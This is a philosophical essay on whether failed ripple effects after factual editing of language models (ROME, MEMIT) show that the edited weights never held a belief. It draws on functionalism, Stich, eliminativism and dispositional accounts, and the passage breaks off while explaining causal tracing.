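# Failed ripple effects after factual editing of language models, and what they show about belief

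## The argument from failed consequences

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a fact that a language model states by rewriting a small part of the model, without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). MEMIT, a later method from the same group, changes thousands of facts at once. Both methods start from a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and replace the object. In the standard example, the object changes from Paris to Rome, and the edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome".

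Changing one fact changes others. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would no longer be the famous tower in Paris. In *But is it really in Rome?*, Thibodeau (2022) edited the tower's location to Rome, mostly in GPT-2, a model from 2019. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions that went past the Colosseum, but it still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower".

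*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the "ripple effect" of an edit as the other facts that must change when the target fact (the one being edited) changes. It found that edited models often fail to update many of these facts. The paper also refers freely to a model's "beliefs". One could conclude from these failures that the rewritten weights never held a belief, only a route by which the model recalled the target fact. Whether that follows depends partly on how these models work and partly on what a belief is.

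### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*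 (2026) compares it to a shared memory because layers add to it rather than replace it.

The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP blocks. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular prompt, including the running vector.

Meng and colleagues proposed that, in the Eiffel Tower prompt, MLP blocks in the middle layers add stored properties of the tower to the running vector at "Tower", the last token of the name. A token can draw only on tokens before it, so the blocks cannot use "is located in" to select a property. They therefore have to supply many properties at once, including the city, as Thibodeau explains in an appendix to *But is it really in Rome?*. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. Locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME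 and MEMIT, are based on this account. They rewrite selected MLP weights in the middle layers, called the edited site, so that the name "Eiffel Tower" calls up Rome.

The change inside the model goes beyond one output word. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares the model's internal features before and after the same edit. The features that appeared include ones for Roman history, mythology and the Church, and those that disappeared include ones for French history.

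### Chalmers on editing beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) asks whether methods like these could reveal what an AI system believes. He distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep, from active judgments, which a person is making now. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode the lasting beliefs and its activations would encode the active judgments.

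Meng and colleagues found their site by causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's vectors, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the clean activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Chalmers observes that this method relies almost wholly on use. A pattern of activity counts as representing the tower's location because of its effects on later output, regardless of what caused it. He writes that editing "in effect edits a system's beliefs", and he finds it notable that the edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

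By his own division, though, causal tracing is evidence about the active judgment, because it alters activations, while editing is evidence about the lasting belief, because it alters weights. A place in the network could matter a good deal to the judgment without being where the lasting belief is stored.

Chalmers then objects that what the edit changes seems fragile. It works in one direction only: "Rome has a tower called" does not bring out the Eiffel Tower. It also seems to attach to words and not to concepts, since "cheese" and "fromage" behave as separate subjects. The method, he concludes, appears not to reveal a robust representation of the proposition. (He has two further complaints, that causal tracing handles one fact at a time and that it does not yet extend to goals or probabilities, but those count against it as a general tool and leave the question about belief where it was.)

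The objection rests on Thibodeau's evidence, which is more mixed than the summary. Editing the model's information about where cheese comes from did not affect "fromage", but it did shift the probabilities for cheddar, feta and gouda, on some prompts enough to change the answer. The edit seems to affect whatever lies close to "cheese" in the model's vector space, which matches neither the word nor the concept.

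### The argument in four steps

Chalmers stops at "not robust". The argument from failed consequences goes further. Let *p* be the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

1. A state is the belief that *p* only if changing that state changes what depends on *p*.
2. The edit changes the site, and with it the model's recall of *p*.
3. What depends on *p* does not change.
4. So the site did not hold the belief that *p*.

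The steps are valid if "changing" means the same thing throughout. The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which rests on the idea that a belief informs other beliefs and guides action, so a state with no such effects is not fully a belief. Researchers who intervene on networks use a related test. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent the state of the board, the model's output changed as expected. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as strong evidence that the model itself uses the representation. But they infer a representation from a successful intervention, while premise 1 requires inferring the absence of a belief from a failed one. An intervention can fail for other reasons, such as being done clumsily.

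Premise 3 is too strong as it stands. The directions past the Colosseum depend on where the tower is, and they did change. A defender has to argue instead that too little changes, and then explain how much change would be enough.

Another problem is that the conclusion, step 4, is about whether the weights before the edit held the belief that the tower is in Paris, while the tests mostly concern whether the weights after the edit hold a belief that it is in Rome. The two questions are easy to confuse because a single edit raises both.

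Suppose the original weights were the model's only store of the tower's location, and every use of the fact drew on them. ROME searches for new content that makes the model output "Rome" after one form of prompt, but the search doesn't require that content to serve the fact's other uses. The edit could therefore remove the old belief without creating a new one, leaving a model that answers "Rome" to the familiar wording and guesses everywhere else. That model would fail every ripple test even though the original weights had held the belief. Something like this may have happened when Thibodeau changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue from English to French. Prompts with his name gave French, but a prompt about "the founder of Amazon" gave Spanish, neither the old answer nor the new one. This is only one completion, and there is none from the unedited model to compare it with, so it does little more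 than illustrate the possibility.

It therefore matters which wrong answers the edited model gives, as well as how many. If an old answer survives, as it does for the famous tower in Paris, a part of the model that the edit didn't change can still produce it. The weights that the edit changed were then not the only source of that answer, though they may have been one.

### Five readings of a failed ripple

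Three kinds of questions help distinguish the possible explanations. A paraphrase rewords the question about the target fact ("Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?"). A reversed question starts from the object ("What is the famous tower in Rome?"). A two-step question requires combining the target fact with another ("Which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?").

| Reading | Paraphrases | Reversed questions | Two-step questions |
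|---|---|---|---|
| Failed inference: the belief changed, but the model did not draw the consequence | Rome, however the question describes the tower | Errors about as common as for facts nobody edited | Errors about as common as for facts nobody edited, and fewer when the model writes out the steps |
| Several stores: the edit changed one of several copies | Rome, except where the wording draws on another copy | Old answer, until a further edit changes the reverse copy | Old answer where a step draws on an unchanged copy; further edits repair it |
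| Retrieval pathway: the edit changed a route to the fact, whose content lies elsewhere | Rome for wordings that use the route, usually those with the tower's name | Old answer | Old answer unless the question uses the route; further edits of this kind repair only the wordings they cover |
| Override: the edit added a stronger association and left the old one in place | Rome, sometimes too insistently; Paris returns when the new signal weakens | Old answer | Old answer, or a stray "Rome" where the answer should be Italy |
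| Whole model: the belief belongs to no single site | Mostly Rome | Often the old answer | A mixture, since a local change shifts only part of what the belief consists in |

The failed-inference reading conflicts most with the argument because it denies premise 1. On this reading, a belief can change even though the model fails to infer the consequences. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, report results that seem at first to fit this reading. They edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and used a prompt that encouraged direct answers without written reasoning. After an edit at layer 5 to the fact needed for the first step, the model correctly answered 92.5% of rephrased questions about that fact and 90.8% of questions about the other fact, but only 28.3% of the two-step questions that combine them.

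But when the edit concerned the fact needed for the second step, the two-step score at the same layer, layer 5, was 3.9%. A general weakness at combining facts would not obviously depend on which fact was edited. He and colleagues explain the difference by the order of the layers. The model completes the first step in early layers and needs the second fact later, after layer 5. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised the score for second-step facts to 10.0% and cut it for first-step facts to 3.3%. On this account, the new fact is present in the network but in a place where the inference cannot use it, which is close to the idea that the network has several stores of facts.

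If the model keeps several copies of a fact, changing one leaves the belief mostly as it was, and a failed ripple shows only that the edit was incomplete. Meng and colleagues concede something like this for reversed questions. They say that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reversal are separate associations, and that changing both takes two edits. For two-step questions, He and colleagues tried writing the same fact into six layers. The score for second-step facts rose from 3.9% to 39.8%, while the score for first-step facts fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. On a separate test of whether similar subjects keep their own facts, the score fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became repetitive. More copies do help with second-step facts, but copies made by ROME are a poor imitation of whatever training produces.

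The argument's conclusion amounts to the retrieval-pathway reading, which fits cases where the question describes the subject without naming it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) gives an example in which an edit moves the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked directly, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. Thibodeau found the same pattern after an edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The change appeared when the prompt used her name, but not when it called her the lead actress of one of her films. In both cases, the edit seems to have changed only what the model retrieves from the name, and nothing behind that pathway. But the model would also give these answers if it stored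 the fact in several places. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to find a place behind the pathway where one change alters the answers to all these questions.

There is more direct evidence for an override in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask, which sets selected weights in the edited layer to zero, on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, zeroing a tenth of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the old answer again in 82% of the new cases. One fixed mask cannot contain 1,700 old answers, so they must have come from what the edit left in place. In the edited models, later attention layers responded so strongly to an amplified signal from the edited layer that the model did not give the old answer. Holmov and colleagues think this explains the failed ripples.

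In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) brought back the old answers without changing the weights, by putting a passage about the old answer before the prompt. When the passage was a Wikipedia summary, models edited with AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method, returned to the old answer in more than 70% of cases. However, Xie and colleagues had filtered the test set for cases that show the effect, and some of the return could be plain copying, since the passage itself mentions the old answer. The stray answers we would expect from an override also occur. He and colleagues found that edited models sometimes give the edited answer regardless of the question.

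Even a clear case of override would not settle step 4. The recovered answer may come from other layers or from the edited site, since ROME adds a correction to the old weights rather than replacing them. The new association can outweigh the old one whether the site stores the fact or only passes it along.

The whole-model reading attributes beliefs to the model as a whole, not to any site within it. Chalmers holds that a system can have beliefs without an architecture built around them. For models whose answers change with the prompt, he borrows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's phrase "in-between believing", which describes people who have no definite belief either way. An edited model that puts the tower in Rome on some prompts and in Paris on others would be such a case. Step 4 is then true, but it is true of every site in every model, whether or not ripple effects fail. This reading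 is also the hardest to test, because if an edit to one site did make every answer consistent with the new fact, a defender could reply that the edit had changed the whole model through that site.

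## The belief role and what it takes to occupy it

Premise 1 of the argument assumes that a belief has characteristic effects, and step 4 assumes that a belief could be located in one group of weights. Functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a mind, supports the first assumption. Only some versions of functionalism allow the second.

### Defining belief by its role

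The most exact version comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used a technique from Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) argued that if "pain" means the state that plays a certain causal role, and a certain neural state turns out to play it, then that neural state is pain. The identity follows from those two premises, so scientists don't have to decide whether to accept it. Many physicalists had held that scientists find a mental state and a neural state occurring together and then decide to treat them as one for the sake of simplicity.

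The method starts from platitudes, the things everybody knows about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions cause one another. A typical one, from Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), is that a person who believes *p*, and comes to believe that if *p* then *q*, will, other things being equal, come to believe *q*. A theory of three platitudes is enough to show how the method works. The theory used here is about the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which the edit is supposed to produce.

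- Learning: being told that the tower is in Rome causes *b*, the belief that the tower is in Rome.
- Inference: *b*, together with being told that Rome is in Italy, causes *c*, the belief that the tower is in Italy, and *c* causes the answer "Italy" when someone asks for the tower's country.
- Action: *b*, together with *d*, a desire to see the tower, causes a trip to Rome.

Write the three together as one long sentence, $T(b, c, d)$. Then replace each mental term with a variable and claim only that something fits:

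$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \exists z\; T(x, y, z)$$

No mental words remain in this sentence. It mentions being told things, answering and travelling, and three unnamed states that connect them. The definition then reads the mental terms back off it:

$$(b, c, d) = \text{the unique } (x, y, z) \text{ such that } T(x, y, z)$$

This defines *b* partly by its effect on *c* and its interaction with *d*, but the definition isn't circular, because it defines all three at once. The belief role is the pattern of causes and effects that $T$ specifies for $x$. The occupant is whatever state has that pattern in a given system. It might be a state of neurons in a person and a state of weights in a language model.

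The rewritten weights are one candidate for $x$. They fill the action part of the belief role fairly well, if a user's request can stand in for a desire, since Thibodeau's edited model gave directions past the Colosseum. They fill the inference part poorly, because the model that He and colleagues edited failed most two-step questions.

The platitude about learning is harder to judge. It concerns what would happen if someone told the model that the tower is in Rome, so it doesn't matter that nobody did. Telling a model something in a prompt doesn't change its weights, so no state of the weights could satisfy the platitude if "being told" meant prompting. The phrase has to mean training on text, for both edited and unedited weights.

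### When a state nearly fits

Common sense is wrong about some things, so probably no state fits all the platitudes exactly. Lewis allowed for this by asking a state to satisfy most of them. With $L$, $I$ and $A$ for learning, inference and action, "most" means any two:

$$(L \wedge I) \vee (L \wedge A) \vee (I \wedge A)$$

A state that satisfied the platitudes about learning and action would then be the belief that the tower is in Rome, even if it never led to the answer "Italy". Premise 1 is stricter because it requires every belief to satisfy the platitude about inference. The definition alone gives no reason to single out that platitude.

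A defender of premise 1 can answer that the miniature theory is misleading because it has only one platitude about inference. Common sense supports a huge number of them, one for each thing that would follow if the tower were in Rome. On a realistic theory, an edited model that misses most consequences fails most of the platitudes, not just a third. This is a good answer, but it makes occupancy a matter of degree. How well a state fits the role depends on how many platitudes it satisfies, how reliably it satisfies each one, and how much each one matters.

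Whether the edited site occupies the belief role also depends on which other candidates it is compared with. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004) describes Lewis's general account, roughly, as the view that the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is the one that comes closest to making it true. Applied to the belief role, this means comparing the edited site with larger parts of the network, such as all the middle MLP blocks together, and a larger part might fit better.

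Requiring a unique occupant also causes a problem. If the model stores several copies of a fact, each might fit the role equally well, and then none of them meets the strict definition. The obvious fix is to count the copies together as one occupant.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich considers how closely something must fit a theory for the theory's terms to refer to it. If it must fit everything the theory says, then almost nothing exists, because almost every theory contains a mistake. The philosopher William Lycan instead lets "belief" refer to an inner state that may have only a few of the properties common sense gives it. By that standard, phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, might exist after all and simply be oxygen. Stich rejects both standards and concludes that when a theory is seriously mistaken, there is often no fact about whether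 its terms refer. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a site that satisfies a middling share of the platitudes is a belief.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

There is another way to describe a state that does part of a belief's work. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asked what separates beliefs from the other psychological states that help to produce them, which he called subdoxastic states. He gives three examples:

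- Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is grammatical without being able to say why. If their minds store rules of grammar, the states that store them are subdoxastic.
- In experiments by Julesz, each eye saw the same pattern of random dots, except that one patch was shifted sideways for one eye. People saw the patch float in front of the rest or behind it. The states that registered the shift are subdoxastic.
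- Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched one but couldn't say what differed. The states that registered the pupils are subdoxastic.

According to Stich, beliefs have two features that these states lack. First, beliefs are accessible to consciousness, so people can ordinarily become aware of what they believe and report it. Second, beliefs are inferentially integrated, or "inferentially promiscuous" in Stich's phrase, because almost any belief, given suitable others, can help lead to almost any other.

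He illustrates integration with a linguist who believes that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist is likely to draw the conclusion about Chomsky if he also believes that the rule holds, but not if his language system merely stores the rule. The isolation also affects how such states are formed. A person could come to believe something about dots on the retina by reading an instrument or trusting a friend, but probably no belief could produce the visual system's own record of the same fact.

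The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that whatever works as a premise in inference is a belief, which would count even retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich replied that subdoxastic states can take part in inference too, and that beliefs differ from them in how widely they connect to other states. So one or two successful consequences, such as the directions past the Colosseum, would not make the edited site a belief.

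As far as integration goes, an edited fact comes fairly close to fitting the subdoxastic description. The model that He and colleagues edited is a little like the linguist, in that it usually had both facts but only sometimes combined them. That is still more integration than a stored rule of grammar would show.

The resemblance doesn't extend to access. Speakers can't state the rules of their grammar, but the edited model immediately answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is. (Stich's criterion also includes conscious awareness, which a printed answer doesn't show.) An edited fact is easy to report but poorly integrated, a combination found in neither grammar nor depth perception.

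The photographs are a better comparison. Some of Hess's subjects might have noticed the pupils if somebody had asked about them. On Stich's preferred account, the question would lead them to form a new belief, with the subdoxastic state as one of its causes. A prompt that names the tower might similarly lead the model to form an active judgment that the tower is in Rome, although its weights held no lasting belief that it was. This is close to the retrieval-pathway reading, and it explains how a model can report a fact that it doesn't believe between prompts.

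But Stich also says that the intuition against belief is weakest in the case of the photographs, because access is possible there and only isolation counts against belief. An edited fact that fails a ripple test is in the same position. The test measures integration, not access, so the state lacks one of Stich's two marks of belief but seems to have at least part of the other. The failure is some reason to call the state subdoxastic, though a weaker one than Stich had for grammar.

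Integration also depends on what a state could lead to, given suitable other beliefs. Stich allows that people don't draw every inference open to them, and that some valid inferences may be psychologically impossible. One failed two-step question therefore shows little, and failures across many kinds of question show more. The inward side of isolation, whether other beliefs can affect the state, doesn't distinguish edited weights from unedited ones, because nothing in a conversation changes any of a model's weights, so they all count as isolated.

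### Four standards for a belief representation

A probe is a small separate model that uses a language model's activations to estimate whether the language model treats a sentence as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

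| Standard | What it requires | What ripple tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs read off the model are mostly true, on questions where it ought to know the answer | Nothing. The edited fact is false on purpose, and a believer can be accurate overall with one false belief |
| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | A good deal, but from the model's answers and not from its internal states |
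| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from cities to numbers | Nothing. A ripple test doesn't read internal states |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to work out what to output | A good deal, since the tests check whether the new fact affects other answers |

None of the four is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy and added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to the data. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original data.

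Their example of use closely resembles a ripple test. A model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

The umbrella test alters an activation, while an edit alters weights. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should stay coherent over time, but they hesitate to deny that a model has beliefs on the grounds that those beliefs fail to cohere across a change of weights. Premise 1 is about such a change. A defender of the premise can cite their standards to show that coherence and use matter to belief, but has to argue separately that a belief's consequences must change with it when someone rewrites the weights.

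Failing these standards would not make the edited site a mere route, either. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something:

- the state carries information about the thing;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing;
- the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

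Yetman leaves open whether such a state is a belief. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle (the part of the network that carries a content), the content itself, and the system's attitude to that content, which are easily confused. A network could carry the content that the tower is in Rome without believing it. The argument from failed consequences moves from "no belief" to "only a route" and leaves out the possibility that the weights represent the fact without amounting to a belief.

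### Whether a belief has a site

So far the edited site has been a candidate that might pass or fail. There may be no suitable candidates at all. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that common sense commits itself to "propositional modularity". (This Ramsey is William, not Frank.) By this they mean that beliefs have three features:

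- they are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time;
- they are semantically interpretable, so that each is a belief about something in particular;
- they play a causal role in producing other beliefs and behaviour.

Their main example is Inspector Clouseau, the detective in the *Pink Panther* films. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief or beliefs led him to this conclusion. He could have used only the belief about the hotel, only the one about the train, or both.

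Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network for which such questions seem to have no answer. Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also generalised a little, classifying "Cats have legs" as true although that proposition was not in its training set.

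No part of the network stands for any single proposition. Each judgment depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many judgments. To illustrate this, they trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many places, and no single difference is the belief that fish have eggs.

They concluded that if human memory works like this, nothing in the head matches the common-sense notion of a belief, so there are no beliefs. This is eliminativism, and they compared beliefs on this view to phlogiston. They took no position on whether human memory does work like this.

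They also considered replies in defense of belief. One was that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network judges a proposition. They answered that beliefs last for years, while these patterns are temporary. Another was that a belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They answered that in a network like A these dispositions can't be separated, so none of them can be active while another is inactive.

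Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store propositions in a discrete way that nobody had yet noticed, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. Locate-and-edit methods matter here because a method that changed exactly one proposition by rewriting identifiable weights would look like such a discovery. ROME is at best a partial case, because what it adds to particular weights need not match what training had stored there.

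Propositional modularity also fits awkwardly with the argument from failed consequences. It supplies the kind of discrete state that could have a site, but it makes failed consequences unsurprising. Ramsey and colleagues describe a man called Henry who learns that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They say he may go on to conclude that the keys aren't in his jacket pocket, and add, "But then again he may not." If a person can gain beliefs one at a time, gaining one without its consequences isn't evidence against its being a belief.

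Egan adds a qualification that helps the defender of premise 1. In a version of the example where Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he must also stop believing that he has unplugged something. Some consequences are so closely tied to a belief that they must change with it. A weaker premise 1 could require only these to change, but it would then exclude most two-step questions.

How far a change should spread may also depend on the format in which a mind stores its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares maps with sentences. Moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from the coast and the direction to the oasis. Changing the sentence "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river" changes no other sentence until somebody draws the inference. Premise 1 is therefore natural for a mind that works with maps, but we should expect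 failed ripples in a mind that works with sentences whenever it hasn't yet drawn the relevant inferences.

### Egan's and Clark's objections

Egan accepts that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes and is committed to something like propositional modularity, but she denies that this requires a separate part of the network for each belief. A representation can be spread over many units and still have effects. Ramsey and colleagues don't try to show that spread-out representations have no effects, as their argument requires.

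She compares a belief with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with one effect. The chemical structure that realises it may have no discrete role in biochemistry, but the gene still causes the disease. Similarly, a belief could be discrete at the level of psychology even if it is scattered across the network. She cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one distributed representation can appear or disappear independently of the others.

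Her own position, which she calls minimalism, is that common sense leaves open how beliefs work inside. Children attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any view about whether beliefs need separate parts. Minimalism still rules out some cases, such as a robot whose limbs and mouth are moved by Martian scientists by remote control. The robot could behave exactly like a person and still have no beliefs, because its behaviour would not come from its own inner states.

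Bogdan makes a similar point with a dilemma in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. If common sense requires only that something makes propositional modularity true, no discovery about networks threatens it. A discovery could threaten it if it required a network whose own parts are modular, but that requirement goes beyond common sense.

Egan also responds to a stricter requirement, which bears more directly on premise 1. The philosopher Martin Davies holds that someone has a concept only if the same inner state is involved in every inference that uses it. A person who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, must use the same mechanism both times. The argument from failed consequences includes a parallel requirement for facts, that a single store should serve every use of the tower's location. Egan replies that common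 sense requires only a common capacity, whatever lies behind it. If she is right, a model with several stores of the fact could still believe that the tower is in Paris.

Andy Clark, another philosopher, tried to keep the causal role of individual beliefs without looking for separate parts. As Stich reports the proposal, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials the emergency number. They would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would still have called without the belief that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, however thoroughly the network mixes the two.

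Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause, although it was one. The test fails whenever another belief would have led to the same conclusion, and Stich thinks this happens often, because people usually have more than one way to reach a conclusion.

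The same reply weakens the argument from failed consequences. Editing a site is a practical version of Clark's test, in which researchers change the state and see whether the answers change. If an old answer survives, the site may never have contributed to it, or a backup may have taken over. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to examine what the site contributes when the unedited model answers, or remove the backup as well.

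### Beliefs without a location

On a dispositional view, a belief has no location because it is a pattern in what the believer does and would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Rudolfo, a being of unknown construction who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside his head. To believe *p*, on the traditional version, is to have dispositions such as these:

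- agreeing when somebody says that *p*;
- being surprised if *p* turns out to be false;
- relying on *p* in making plans;
- agreeing to *q* when somebody shows that it follows from *p*.

The last of these is weaker than what a ripple test requires. A two-step question requires the model to find the connection itself, while the disposition only has to appear once someone has pointed the connection out, so an edited model could fail the question and still have the disposition.

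The standard objection to dispositionalism is that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off the rain. A definition of belief that mentions these other states seems to use the notions it was meant to explain. The Ramsey–Lewis method can avoid this problem by defining all these states together. A dispositionalist can use this method and keep the platitudes about belief without looking for an inner state that occupies the belief role.

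Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a view of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would score higher. They asked sixteen questions about each case, some to be answered with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

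They then asked whether a single number per case, *z*, could account for all sixteen answers. It stands for how strongly the model believes, say, that the player is the werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their model is:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means "yes", and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ maps probabilities onto the entire number line. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the question but not on the case. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without this restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

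Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. They did not locate a belief inside any model, and they leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

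This supports the idea that a model can have beliefs before anyone locates them inside it. It gives weaker support to premise 1, because all sixteen questions about a case concern the same unknown, such as whether one player is the werewolf. The results therefore show that a belief guides many decisions, but not that it affects the model's beliefs about other facts, which is what ripple tests measure. The model also gets the cases from the prompt, whereas it learned the tower's location in training.

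In their results, the fit improved with model capability. Much of the editing evidence described so far comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are older and weaker than any model they tested. A failed ripple in GPT-J may therefore be a sign that GPT-J has few coherent beliefs about anything, in which case it is weak evidence about the edited weights in particular.

The other result comes from Smolin and Wilder, who had two models reason about a case several times and give a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. Part of what such a model believes at a given moment therefore depends on the text in its context, and no edit to the weights could directly change that part.

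### Which versions leave room for the edited site

Lewis's version leaves the most room for a belief to be located at the edited site, because it identifies a belief with whatever occupies the role, and a local state can occupy it. The site can depend on other parts of the network. Later attention layers have to carry "Rome" to the end of the prompt, just as a belief needs a desire before it leads to action. But the site has to fit the role better than the other candidates, including larger parts of the network that contain it.

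On Ramsey and colleagues' reading of propositional modularity, the edited site could occupy the belief role only if the network stores facts separately. If the network stores them as Network A does, neither the site nor anything else in the network held a belief, and failed ripple effects would be irrelevant. On Egan's minimalism, several scattered parts of the network could occupy the role together, and the site could be one of them. Changing that part might change some of the belief's consequences and leave others alone, and the belief could still be real.

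Other functionalists identify a belief with having some state or other that plays the role, not with the state itself. Like the dispositional view, theirs leads to the whole-model reading, on which the site can help explain a belief but can't be one.

So failed ripples can count against the edited site only on a view like Lewis's, where a local state could have been the belief but turns out not to be. On such a view, a state can still be a belief if it fails to satisfy some of the platitudes. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the edited site fails to satisfy too many of them, and that the original weights did no better.

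## What ROME and MEMIT change

How much failed ripple effects count against the edited site or the original weights depends on how the edit changes the weights. The mathematics of the edit shows that change more clearly than the edited model's answers do.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues decided where to edit by causal tracing. This method runs the model on a prompt normally, runs it again with noise added to the subject's vectors, and then repeats the noisy run, each time restoring the clean vector for one token at one layer and letting the model compute everything after that point as usual. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors.

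Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the researchers restore activation $h$. Two differences then matter:

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

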